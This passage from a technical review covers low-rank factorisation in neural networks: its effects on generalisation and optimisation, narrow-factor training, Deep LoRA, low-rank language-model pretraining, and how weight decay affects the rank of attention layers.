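The usual explanation for the gains is that a low-rank matrix can fit less noise. Suppose the ideal 64 by 64 matrix has rank 4 and the training data give each entry with a small independent error. A full-rank fit reproduces the errors in all 4,096 entries. A rank-4 fit has only 4 × (64 + 64 − 4) = 496 degrees of freedom, so it picks up about 12% of the squared error. It still captures the signal, which lies in the four directions that the fit keeps.

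If the ideal matrix has rank 30, the same restriction also removes signal. Huh and colleagues tested this with linear regression tasks of rank 4, 16 and 30. On the rank-4 and rank-16 tasks, networks of every depth reached zero training error but differed in their error on new data. Deeper networks did better on the rank-4 task, and shallower networks did better on the rank-30 task.

Very deep networks may not even fit the training data. In another experiment, Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks without weight decay to reproduce linear maps of rank 1 to 64 from 128 examples. The networks were 64 units wide and up to about 60 layers deep. Shallow networks fitted every map within about 1,000 passes through the data. The training loss of deeper networks rose with both depth and rank, and the deep networks failed to fit the data even after 24,000 passes, with ten learning rates and several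 random starts tried.

This failure may only be a very long delay. Huh and colleagues report the training loss of a deep linear network on a rank-24 task at different learning rates. At the best rate, the loss reached 0.08 after 3,000 passes and was still 0.08 after 10,000. At one-fifth of that rate, it was still falling, from 0.17 to 0.10 between the same two points. The singular-value equation predicts such plateaus because small singular values grow slowly. In the product of 16 random 32 by 32 matrices, the 24th singular value starts out roughly 100,000 times smaller than the largest. For a practitioner with a fixed amount of training, accuracy suffers whether the failure is permanent or only a delay.

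### Relying on too few features

A strong preference for simple solutions can also make a network ignore useful information. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets in which several features predict the label. They call a feature simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes. One dataset has a simple feature that allows at most 95% accuracy and 49 complex ones that each allow 100%.

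Fully connected networks trained on this dataset reached only 94% to 95% accuracy on new examples, but reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. In a second dataset, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but four standard convolutional networks used only the digit.

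These networks had no added linear layers, and simplicity in this sense is different from low rank, so the experiments show a risk by analogy. But products of matrices can behave similarly. In the single-measurement example from the theory of gradient descent, the output is the first singular value plus half the second, and it has to equal 1. This resembles a network with a strong cue and a weak one. A single matrix, a product of two and a product of three all fit the training data perfectly, but the products rely almost entirely on the strong cue. If that cue disappears after training, the remaining output is 0.20 for the single matrix, 0.016 for two factors and 0.003 for three.

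### Does low rank explain generalisation?

Theorists have tried to turn the argument about noise into a guarantee about the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new data and its loss on the training data. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on this gap that holds with high probability.

Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, proved a bound that grows like

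Cᴸ · L · r · √(h/m) · (the product of the layers' largest singular values),

where L is the number of layers, r the highest rank of any layer, h the largest width, m the number of training examples and C a constant. The theorem assumes independent examples, inputs of limited length, a piecewise linear activation function such as ReLU, and a loss between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the output. Earlier bounds that multiply the layers' Frobenius norms grow like r^(L/2) for such networks. Pinto and colleagues avoid this because the spread of a network's possible outputs depends on the lowest rank along the chain of layers, not on the product of all the ranks.

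For ten layers of width 512 and rank 10, with largest singular values of 1, trained on CIFAR's 50,000 images, the expression comes to about 10 even with C set to 1. The loss cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. Ledent and colleagues argue that C is at least 11, which would make the bound about 26 billion times larger. Pinto and colleagues believe that the factor Cᴸ comes from their method of proof and may be avoidable. Without it, their bound improves on two well-known older ones only if the rank is smaller than the number of layers.

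Ledent and colleagues' bound, from October 2025, has no such exponential constant and also covers matrices that are only approximately low-rank. The proof splits each matrix's singular values at a threshold. The few large ones form a low-rank matrix, which has few free parameters, and the rest form a matrix with a small norm. The Schatten-p penalty measures how well this split works, and p can differ between layers and be chosen after training. For deep linear networks, the bound can also use the sum of the factors' squared norms, which weight decay shrinks.

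When the ranks are exactly low, the number of examples needed is roughly L³ plus L times the sum, over layers, of rank × (input width + output width). For the same ten-layer network, that is about 1 million, compared with 26 million without accounting for rank. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. The lower figure is still 20 times the size of CIFAR. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks. They also note that small networks may not have low-rank weights, and that most research on rank collapse concerns the activations rather than the weights.

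At fixed norms, both bounds improve whenever the rank falls, because they limit the generalisation gap and not the error itself. Even with tighter constants, they could not be used to predict that four factors will beat eight, or that lower effective rank will accompany worse accuracy, as it did in Garrod and colleagues' MNIST models. The bounds make it plausible that low rank helps a network generalise, but they don't show that it caused the gains above.

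### The case for easier optimisation

The main rival explanation is that added layers help gradient descent find a better solution in the time available. Guo and colleagues credit their gains to over-parameterization, which they found reduced "gradient confusion". Confusion is high when different batches produce gradients in opposing directions, so a step that helps one batch harms another. They also found that expanded networks usually settled in flatter regions of the loss. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the work, advised caution about using a qualitative result to explain the better performance. *DO-Conv* raises the question of whether over-parameterization and normalisation work for the same reasons.

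If low rank caused the gains, penalising rank directly should produce them too. Huh and colleagues tried this on their six-layer network. The table leaves out two of their penalties, neither of which did better than the ℓ1 penalty.

| Change to training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| Low-rank starting values | 86.8 | 57.2 |
| Penalty on effective rank | 86.9 | 57.2 |
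| Penalty on nuclear norm | 87.0 | 58.1 |
| Penalty on stable rank | 87.6 | 58.3 |
| ℓ1 penalty (sum of absolute weights) | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Two factors | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| Two factors and squared-weight penalty | 89.6 | 61.1 |
| Two factors and ℓ1 penalty | 89.7 | 63.3 |

Huh and colleagues conclude that factors combine two biases, from gradient descent and from the shape of the parameter space, and that no single penalty reproduces their combined effect. A simpler reading is that much of the gain has little to do with rank. The best penalty on CIFAR-100 acts on individual weights, while the penalties on effective rank and nuclear norm help little. A squared-weight penalty on the two factors, which pushes their product toward low rank, makes no difference on CIFAR-100. Some of these gains may also be small because the penalty strengths were poorly chosen, so the table is not decisive.

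Training errors help to separate the explanations, because easier optimisation should lower them while a limit on fitting noise should not. Guo and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels and recorded both errors. These are their results in per cent for CIFAR-100, with 7 by 7 kernels and 20% of the labels corrupted:

| Training | Training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.3 | 55.7 |
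| Fully connected layers expanded | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| Expand-CL | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| Expand-CK | 56.4 | 51.4 |

Expand-CL slightly lowers both training and test error, which is consistent with easier optimisation. Expand-CK generalises much better at the same training error, but its bias towards centred kernels could be the cause. Expanding the fully connected layers raises both errors, as we would expect if a restriction removed signal.

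Easier optimisation currently looks like the better explanation for the accuracy gains in compact networks and networks without normalisation. Compact networks struggle to fit their training data, so preventing them from fitting noise can't help much. Low rank has stronger support as an explanation in the regression tasks, where networks with equal training error had different errors on new data. It may also matter in larger classifiers that overfit. With four factors per layer, Huh and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network had responses of lower rank and overfitted less than the ordinary network.

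### A test for one's own task

Comparing training and validation loss shows which effect dominates. One can train the network with N = 1 and N = 2, using at least three random starts and tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each N. The final losses should be measured with augmentation and dropout switched off, and the test data should not be used to make any choices.

| Training loss with factors | Validation loss with factors | Likely meaning |
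|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | The factors prevent the network from fitting noise |
| Lower | Lower | Training has become easier, so longer ordinary training may do as well |
| Higher | Higher | The factors suppress directions that the task needs |
| Same or lower | Higher | The network overfits more or relies on the wrong features |

Two further checks address rank directly. The first is to truncate the ordinary network's singular values step by step and measure training and validation loss. If validation loss holds steady or falls while training loss rises, the removed directions were mostly fitting noise. Alkhouri and colleagues saw a mild case of this in a two-factor convolutional network, which was slightly more accurate with about 65% of its singular values than with all of them.

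The second check is to multiply the factors of the N = 2 network together and continue training the result as an ordinary network, with little weight decay. The control is the factored network, trained for the same number of extra steps. If only the merged network improves on both training and validation data, and its effective rank rises, the factors were suppressing useful directions. Lower weight decay or fewer expanded layers should then help.

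Average accuracy can hide a reliance on too few features. Shah and colleagues detect this by shuffling one feature at a time across the test examples, which removes its information about the label. If accuracy does not change, the network ignores that feature, and if accuracy drops to chance, the network depends on it entirely. Comparing the results for networks trained with and without the added layers shows whether those layers made the model rely on fewer features. Where features are hard to isolate, as in photographs, accuracy on unusual subgroups is a rougher substitute.

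## Training narrow factors from the start

Full-width factors take extra memory during training, and truncation later discards most of their entries. In deep linear networks, if the target matrix has low rank and the factors start as small orthogonal matrices, training changes each factor only within a small fixed subspace. Much narrower factors can therefore follow almost the same training path with less memory. In networks with activation functions, this holds only approximately, and narrow factors that start in the wrong subspace can get stuck.

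### Where a factor can change

Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, proved the first version of this result. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation*, gave it for N factors, each d by d, whose product should match a fully known target Φ. The loss is ½‖W_N···W₁ − Φ‖². The theorem assumes that:

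- Φ has rank at most r, and 2r is less than d;
- each factor W_j starts as a positive number ε_j times an orthogonal matrix, so all its singular values equal ε_j;
- training uses plain gradient descent on this loss, with or without weight decay.

Then there are fixed orthogonal matrices U_j and V_j such that, at every step,

```
            |  M_j      0     |
W_j  =  U_j |                 |  V_jᵀ
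            |   0     ρ_j · I |
```

All the learning happens in the 2r by 2r block M_j. The factor's other d − 2r singular values all equal ρ_j, and their directions never change. Each step multiplies ρ_j by 1 − ηλ − ηP, where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and P the product of the squared ρ values of the other factors. With three factors that start at 0.001 and no weight decay, P is 10⁻¹², so ρ_j hardly changes. With weight decay, it shrinks to zero. The theorem requires the orthogonal start but, unlike the singular-value equation, doesn't require infinitesimal steps or balanced factors.

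We can see why this holds by following a unit vector v through the untrained factors. Each factor turns the vector and scales it by ε_j, and the output of the last factor points in some direction u. We call v idle if Φv = 0 and Φᵀu = 0. Each condition removes at most r dimensions, so the idle directions span at least d − 2r dimensions. The gradient for a factor contains W − Φ, where W is the product of all the factors. Along an idle direction, the Φ term is zero and the rest of the gradient points along the factor's own output for that direction. The step therefore changes the length of this output but not its direction, so every idle direction stays idle and the same argument applies to the next step.

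For d = 1,000, r = 5 and three factors, the learning blocks contain 300 numbers, while the full factors contain 3 million. A compressed network can train just these blocks between two fixed outer matrices of 1,000 by 10. Finding the outer matrices requires one gradient of the full-width first factor and one matrix decomposition, which together take about as much computation as a single full-width training step. If all factors start at 0.001, the product of the compressed network's factors never differs from that of the full-width network's by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ in Frobenius norm.

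The 2023 version also covers networks that map inputs to outputs, provided the inputs are whitened (rescaled to be uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction). In that case, the result holds if the number of outputs K is small, and the moving subspace has 2K dimensions.

### When part of the target is missing

If Φ is fully known, truncating its singular value decomposition solves the problem without training. Matrix completion, where some entries are missing, is a more useful test. The first gradient then comes from a matrix with zeros in place of the missing entries, and the main directions of that matrix are somewhat wrong. In 2024, Yaras and colleagues completed a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5 from 20% of its entries. The compressed network with fixed outer matrices diverged from the full-width one. Training the outer matrices as well, at a hundredth of the learning rate,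 corrected this. The compressed network then converged about five times faster in running time than the full-width network, and about three times faster than randomly started factors of similar width.

Kwon, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, build the narrow network directly from the data:

1. Choose a width r̂ that is at least the true rank r.
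2. Form a surrogate for the unknown matrix by averaging the measurement matrices, each weighted by its measured value. In matrix completion this is the observed matrix with zeros in the gaps, up to a constant.
3. Compute the surrogate's top r̂ singular vectors. Set the last factor (d by r̂) to ε times the output directions and the first (r̂ by d) to ε times the input directions.
4. Set each of the N − 2 inner factors (r̂ by r̂) to ε times the identity.
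5. Train everything by gradient descent, with learning rate η for the inner factors and αη for the outer two.

The network has 2dr̂ + (N − 2)r̂² parameters. For d = 1,000, N = 3 and r̂ = 20, that is 40,400, compared with 3,000,000 at full width and 1,000,000 for a single ordinary matrix. Khodak and colleagues' spectral initialisation also uses singular vectors, but it takes them from a random matrix, so they contain no information about the task.

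Kwon and colleagues trained the outer factors two to five times faster than the inner ones, whereas Yaras and colleagues slowed theirs a hundredfold. This difference is probably due to the factors' initial scale. Kwon's outer factors start at ε and have to grow, while Yaras's start with singular values of 1 and only need to turn slightly. A very large α makes Kwon's training diverge, and it caused overfitting on film ratings.

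If r̂ is below r, training cannot reach the target. Too large an r̂ does much less harm. When the target is fully known, the surplus singular values start at εᴺ and only shrink. Kwon and colleagues also prove that in this case the narrow network's error never exceeds the full-width network's, assuming that singular values grow one at a time. This advantage comes from the starting values rather than the narrow width. The narrow network starts with the target's singular vectors, while the full-width one has to learn them, and the theorem holds even when r̂ = d.

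### What the narrow network achieved

The experiments with missing data are better evidence. With 30% of the entries observed in a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 10, three narrow factors with r̂ = 20 had a lower recovery error throughout training than three full-width ones. Alternating minimisation, an older method that solves for two thin factors in turn, fitted the observed entries but failed to recover the others because r̂ was too high. Depth mattered here too, as the narrow and full-width networks both recovered the matrix poorly with only two factors and very few observations, and the narrow one was slightly worse.

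Kwon and colleagues report a more than twofold gain in training efficiency. On the MovieLens film ratings, the narrow network reached the full-width network's error about five times faster. The gains were smaller in their other timings, where total training time fell from 184 to 110 seconds for a 100 by 100 matrix and from 511 to 381 seconds for a 300 by 300 one. These totals include the singular value decomposition, which took less than a tenth of a second.

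They then replaced one layer near the output of two ordinary networks with three factors, using r̂ = 40 for ten classes:

| Network and data | Expanded layer | Accuracy (%) | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | One matrix | 89.9 | 1.85 million | 83 s |
| | Three full-width factors | 90.2 | 3.08 million | 96 s |
| | Three narrow factors | 90.3 | 1.30 million | 55 s |
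| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | One matrix | 84.7 | 25.2 million | 32.8 min |
| | Three full-width factors | 84.9 | 44.1 million | 45.8 min |
| | Three narrow factors | 84.9 | 23.8 million | 31.4 min |

The narrow factors trained 1.7 and 1.5 times faster than the full-width ones at the same accuracy. They saved almost no time compared with the ordinary transformer, because only one layer changed. The accuracy gains are small, and on the transformer they are within the variation between runs. The table's caption describes the times as those needed to reach 99% test accuracy, but none of these networks reached that level, so the caption probably refers to some other threshold.

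### Activation functions blur the subspace

Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to two-layer networks with a smooth activation function in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*. They train only the first layer, on whitened inputs with squared error. Its weight changes outside a 2K-dimensional subspace are then small at each step, though no longer zero. With a ReLU, which is not smooth, even the first step can change the weights noticeably outside that subspace.

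To test the idea on deeper networks, they built a four-layer perceptron for FashionMNIST whose hidden layers work in 2K = 20 dimensions instead of 784. This cut the number of trained parameters from 1.2 million to 40,000 and the arithmetic per step by a factor of about 30. When the narrow network started in the subspace computed from the first gradient, its test loss and accuracy followed those of the full network almost exactly. It settled at a clearly worse solution when it started in a random subspace of the same size.

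The difference was larger in the classifier layers of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. When the convolutions were also training, the narrow version with the right subspace came close to the full one, although it took more epochs, whereas the version with a random subspace never did better than chance. When the convolutions were frozen, even the version with the right subspace lost 5 to 10 points of accuracy, and doubling its width recovered much of the loss. So 2K dimensions can be too few in practice. These narrow networks have activation functions between their layers, so they are indirect evidence about added linear layers, but starting values probably matter there too.

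### Deep LoRA

LoRA fine-tuning adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix. In 2024, Yaras and colleagues introduced Deep LoRA, which replaces the two thin matrices with three full-width factors and then compresses their product, as in matrix completion. The compressed form has a d by r matrix, three r by r matrices and an r by d matrix. The three inner matrices train at the full learning rate. The two outer matrices start from values computed from the first gradient on the new task and train at a hundredth of that rate.

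Deep LoRA needs only 3r² more parameters per layer than LoRA, or 192 at r = 8. On the language model BERT, with 72 adapted layers, a training step took 106 milliseconds, compared with 102 for LoRA, and memory use rose from 12.53 to 12.65 GB.

The main comparison used eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with 1,024 training examples each and ten random draws. Both methods used r = 8. The standard errors here are calculated from the variances that Yaras and colleagues give.

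| Task | Gain over LoRA (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| QNLI | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| RTE | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| SST-2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| STS-B | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| MNLI | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| QQP | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| MRPC | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The average gain is 2.8 points, or 1.9 without CoLA. The gain is clear on CoLA, QNLI and STS-B, but could be due to chance on the last three tasks in the table.

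Deep LoRA's advantage over LoRA grew as training data decreased. On STS-B, a test of judging how similar two sentences are, the advantage was largest with 16 training examples. With 256 examples, every LoRA update had rank 8, the maximum available, while most Deep LoRA updates had rank 4 or less, and more than half were zero. Deep LoRA's performance also dropped less when r was set too high. On a text-generation task with 16 examples, the larger model T5 scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher with Deep LoRA than with LoRA on five of six quality measures, and practically the same on the sixth.

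This matches the theory of three factors, which predicts that weak directions stay near zero unless the data affect them strongly. However, a LoRA of rank 2 or 4 might have closed part of the gap on GLUE, and the experiments don't cover large datasets or models of current size. Yaras and colleagues also found that, on 16 examples of STS-B, the compressed update converged about as fast as the full-width product, while random narrow factors took much longer. As with LoRA, the method makes the update smaller but doesn't shrink the model.

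### Pretraining at a fixed low rank

A more radical approach represents the weight matrix W of every layer in a new language model as a product ABᵀ of two thin factors throughout training. Ordinary optimisers work badly with this factorisation. If A grows tenfold while B shrinks tenfold, W is unchanged, but AdamW still takes steps of roughly the same size in B, and each step now changes W ten times as much. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, tracked one attention matrix and found that the largest singular value of its updates was 10 to 30 times higher than in ordinary training. Earlier methods avoided the resulting loss spikes by keeping some full-rank weights during training or by starting from a full-rank model.

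Their remedy, Spectron, limits the change in the product. It takes the averaged gradient of each factor, sets all its singular values to one, and multiplies the result by

η / (‖A‖₂ + ‖B‖₂ + 1),

where ‖·‖₂ is the largest singular value. The product then moves by at most η along any input of length one. If ‖A‖₂ and ‖B‖₂ are both 3 and η is 0.01, for example, each factor's step has singular values of about 0.0014. With ranks of a quarter of the layer width, a model of 454 million parameters matched the validation loss of an ordinary model of 780 million for the same total training compute. The smaller model needs less arithmetic per word, so it can read more text within that budget. The result shows that language models can do without a full-width phase, at least at this size.

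It is harder to tell what they lose by skipping it. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) trained models of three sizes with five low-rank methods. Two of the methods restrict the weights themselves. SLTrain adds a sparse matrix to a low-rank product, and CoLA (unrelated to the GLUE task) puts an activation function between two thin factors. GaLore keeps full-rank weights and uses compression only in the optimiser. ReLoRA repeatedly merges low-rank updates into the weights. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

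| Method | 60 million | 130 million | 350 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.1 | 25.1 | 19.4 |
| GaLore | 34.9 | 25.6 | 19.9 |
| CoLA | 33.5 | 25.8 | 19.6 |
| SLTrain | 35.7 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
| ReLoRA | 42.8 | 35.9 | 30.0 |

The fifth method, Fira, which also keeps full-rank weights, had the lowest perplexity at every size, lower even than ordinary training. SLTrain's disadvantage grew slightly with size, from 5% to 6%. ReLoRA's original recipe begins with a phase of ordinary training, which Shivagunde and colleagues left out. ReLoRA's poor result suggests that this phase helps, but they did not run ReLoRA with it, so they could not measure how much.

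The models differed despite having similar perplexity. Ordinary training produced weights with higher effective and stable rank than any of the low-rank methods did. Along the straight line between the weights of two models trained by different methods, the loss rose about 2 to 8 above the average of the endpoints, and this barrier grew during training. In every layer, CoLA's internal responses pointed in directions unrelated to those of the ordinary model.

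None of this is necessarily a defect. CoLA led in several categories of downstream tasks at the two larger sizes, and compression needs lower rank. Shivagunde and colleagues also ran each method only once, so they could not measure how large a barrier arises by chance between two ordinary runs. The more practical drawback of a fixed rank is that it must be chosen correctly for every layer before training starts.

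### Choosing between full-width and narrow factors

Merging two full-width factors before use keeps the extra training time near 1%, so training time is seldom a good reason to avoid them. Better reasons are that they take more memory and can never make training use less compute than an ordinary network needs.

Full-width factors suit a network trained from scratch when its ranks aren't known in advance, especially if they differ between layers or the final size is undecided. One training run can yield several compressed models. Full width also avoids the risk of starting in a bad subspace.

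Narrow factors suit fine-tuning on little data and problems where the rank has a reliable upper limit, such as matrix recovery. They are also the only choice when the full-width network does not fit in memory. Their width should exceed the expected rank, by at least a factor of two where memory allows, and their starting directions should come from the data or the first gradient. AdamW alone is risky for pretraining with narrow factors throughout, and the optimiser should limit how far the factors' product moves at each step.

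A middle course is to start training at full width and truncate the factors early. Kliegl and colleagues truncated their factored speech recogniser after 15 of 80 passes and lost almost nothing, so a short full-width phase may be enough to find the useful directions. Whether that holds for large language models is unknown, since neither Janson and colleagues nor Shivagunde and colleagues tested it.

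## Attention layers, which already multiply matrices

Even without added layers, a transformer's attention layers multiply two matrices with no activation function between them, so ordinary weight decay already penalizes the rank of their product. The usual decay of 0.1 clearly lowers this rank in small language models but leaves it nearly full in a newer model with about a billion parameters. The total decay applied during training explains only part of this difference.

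### Two products in every head

An attention layer lets each token, a word or part of a word stored as a vector of d numbers, collect information from other tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each head, a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, both d_h by d, map the token vectors down to d_h numbers. The score between tokens x and y is

(W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y.

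As *SVD-Attention* (2026) points out, the attention scores depend on the query and key weight matrices only through their product, whose rank is at most the head dimension d_h. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.

The value matrix W_V and the output matrix P form the other product. The head multiplies each token by W_V, averages the results using the softmax weights, and multiplies the average by P. Because averaging combines different tokens while the matrices act on one token vector at a time, the head would give the same output if it multiplied each token by PW_V before averaging.

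Weight decay on either pair therefore amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on its product, as it does with two added factors. The main difference is that these factors are narrow. In the 125-million-parameter language model that Kobayashi and colleagues trained, d is 756 and d_h is 64, so each product is a 756 by 756 matrix of rank at most 64.

### Rank falls as decay rises

Kobayashi and colleagues measure rank with what they call the pseudo-rank, the fraction of the singular values, taken from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of their sum. If a head has 64 equal singular values, its pseudo-rank is 61/64, or 0.95. The measure can change abruptly near the threshold. With 32 singular values of 1 and 32 of 0.1, the pseudo-rank is 0.73. If the smaller values shrink to 0.05, it drops to 0.50, although the effective rank falls only from 43 to 39.

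The smallest test used a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Given 20 pairs of tokens followed by a token repeated from one of the pairs, the model had to output that token's partner. Stronger weight decay on the attention layers lowered the rank of both matrix products and made their factors balance sooner, although the theory does not guarantee this for AdamW, the optimiser used.

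They then trained the 125-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, and a vision transformer on ImageNet for 24 hours. In both models, they varied the decay only on the attention layers. The rank of both products fell as decay rose, and was noticeably lower with a decay of 0.1 than with none.

They also examined Meta's pretrained language model Llama 2 7B. In nearly every head, the nuclear norm of the product almost equals half the sum of the two factors' squared norms, so decay on these heads penalises the nuclear norm. This does not show that decay lowered the heads' rank or balanced the factors. Two independent random matrices of the same shape (128 by 4,096) and scale already satisfy the equality to within about 1%, because their rows are almost perpendicular and almost equally long.

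### Some decay helps and more hurts

The table shows how this penalty affects the language model's quality, measured by perplexity on new text. The columns give the decay on the attention layers, and the rows give the decay on the feed-forward layers.

| Feed-forward decay | 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.01 | 11.98 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.01 | 11.94 | 11.95 | 11.94 | 11.89 | 11.97 |
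| 0.025 | 11.89 | 11.90 | 11.90 | 11.80 | 11.92 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.71 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.65 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

An attention decay of 0.1 is best in every row. In the last row, perplexity falls from 11.63 without attention decay to 11.52 at 0.1, then rises to 11.58 at 0.25. Most standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.04, so that rise could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the same pattern in all five rows. Feed-forward decay has a larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.25 lowers perplexity by 0.36 to 0.44, and the best value may be above 0.25.

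Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that some rank reduction helps this model and too much harms it. The table supports that conclusion only indirectly, because decay also changes the size of the weights and the effective learning rate. A better test would apply Frobenius decay, which does not favour low rank, to each product. Khodak and colleagues applied it to attention, together with spectral initialisation, and improved both translation and language-model pretraining. Their result hints that the rank penalty harms performance, although the improvement may have come from the initialisation.

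### Higher decay and later fine-tuning

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a pretrained model learns new tasks, which it calls plasticity. Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different amounts of weight decay on nearly all their weights, then fine-tuned them. The table shows which decay values gave the lowest loss after pretraining and which gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets.

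| Model | Training tokens | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 10 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 30 billion | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 210 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 |

They tried only three decay values for the 4-billion-parameter model and four for the longer OLMo-2 run, so the best values they found are approximate. In the longer run, raising decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved the fine-tuned model. Higher pretraining decay remained better when they varied the learning rates and the fine-tuning batch size and decay.

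They measured attention rank with the same formula as Kobayashi and colleagues but got a different result. In OLMo-2-1B trained on 30 billion tokens, the query-key and value-output products both have nearly full rank at a decay of 0.1. A decay of 1.0 roughly halves the rank of the query-key product, while the value-output product stays close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product barely changes up to a decay of 1.0, but above that it collapses and performance drops sharply.

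Han and colleagues suggest that lower rank keeps the query-key product from fitting noise in the pretraining text, which could make the model more adaptable. Higher weight decay also reduced overfitting and made the sentiment and topic of a text easier to read from the model's internal activations. Since decay acted on the whole model, any of these changes could explain the better fine-tuning. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for all three explanations is correlational.

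### What could reconcile the two results

The measure of rank and the optimiser cannot explain the gap, because both studies used the same formula and AdamW. They applied very different amounts of decay, however, even at the same coefficient. The quantity S from the advice on choosing λ, which is λ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps, measures this amount. The published training settings give these values:

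| Run | Decay | Steps | S | Rank of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 0.1 | 103,000 | 5.6 | Clearly reduced |
| OLMo-2-1B, 30 billion tokens | 0.1 | 14,300 | 0.3 | Nearly full |
| OLMo-2-1B, 30 billion tokens | 1.0 | 14,300 | 3.1 | Query-key halved, value-output nearly full |
| OLMo-2-1B, 210 billion tokens | 0.1 | 100,000 | About 3.5 | Lower than with 30 billion tokens |

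The smaller model trained on fewer tokens but for seven times as many steps and at a higher learning rate. Decay alone would have shrunk its weights by more than 99%, compared with 27% in the short OLMo-2 run. S explains the differences among these four runs well.

It does not explain why the released version of OLMo-2-1B, which trained for far longer, still has nearly full rank. Han and colleagues suspect the learning-rate schedule. The released model's learning rate fell gradually throughout training, while the rate in the 210-billion-token run stayed constant until a final decline. They did not test this by changing only the schedule.

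Batch size is another possible explanation. Under AdamW, the effective penalty on a weight grows with the typical size of its gradient, much of which is noise. The OLMo-2 runs used batches of about 2.1 million tokens, compared with 97,000 for the smaller model. A batch 22 times larger reduces gradient noise by a factor of roughly 4.7, which would weaken the penalty however long training lasts.

The architectures differ too. The 125-million-parameter model adds position information to its inputs, so nothing comes between its query and key matrices. OLMo-2 has two operations between these matrices (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). QK-norm rescales the queries and keys to a standard size, and rotary embeddings rotate them by angles that depend on the tokens' positions.

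With QK-norm, making W_Q or W_K smaller does not change the attention scores. Li (2026) argues in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* that ordinary weight decay then changes only the size of these matrices and does not directly simplify the function they compute. In a small transformer with QK-norm trained on modular addition, the matrices' stable rank stayed around 25 under ordinary decay. But QK-norm does not appear to be the main reason for OLMo-2's high rank, because decay affected its query-key product more than its value-output product, and QK-norm should have caused the reverse. Decay may still lower the rank indirectly, since normalised matrices change direction faster when they are smaller.

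*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives a formula showing that, with rotary embeddings, the attention score depends on W_QᵀRW_K, where R is a rotation set by the distance between the two tokens. The plain product W_QᵀW_K then describes only the score of a token with itself, and weight decay no longer corresponds exactly to a penalty on that product's nuclear norm. Llama 2 also uses rotary embeddings, which further limits what can be concluded from the near-equality of its norms.

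The amount of decay is the best-supported explanation for the short runs, and batch size seems the most promising one for the released model. Trained attention layers are not always low-rank. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) examined the query-key product of every head in five language models and found that it was not strongly compressible.

### Setting decay for attention separately

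Attention and feed-forward layers should have separate decay coefficients. In the perplexity table, the best attention decay was 0.1, while feed-forward layers still benefited from 0.25. *AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, which adjusted each matrix's decay every 500 steps. Matrices with a few dominant singular values, typically the query and key matrices, received less decay. Others, typically the feed-forward matrices, received up to 4.5 or 7.5 times as much. Compared with the best uniform setting, this lowered perplexity from 32.39 to 31.56 in a 60-million-parameter model, but only from 14.66 to 14.55 in a billion-parameter model.

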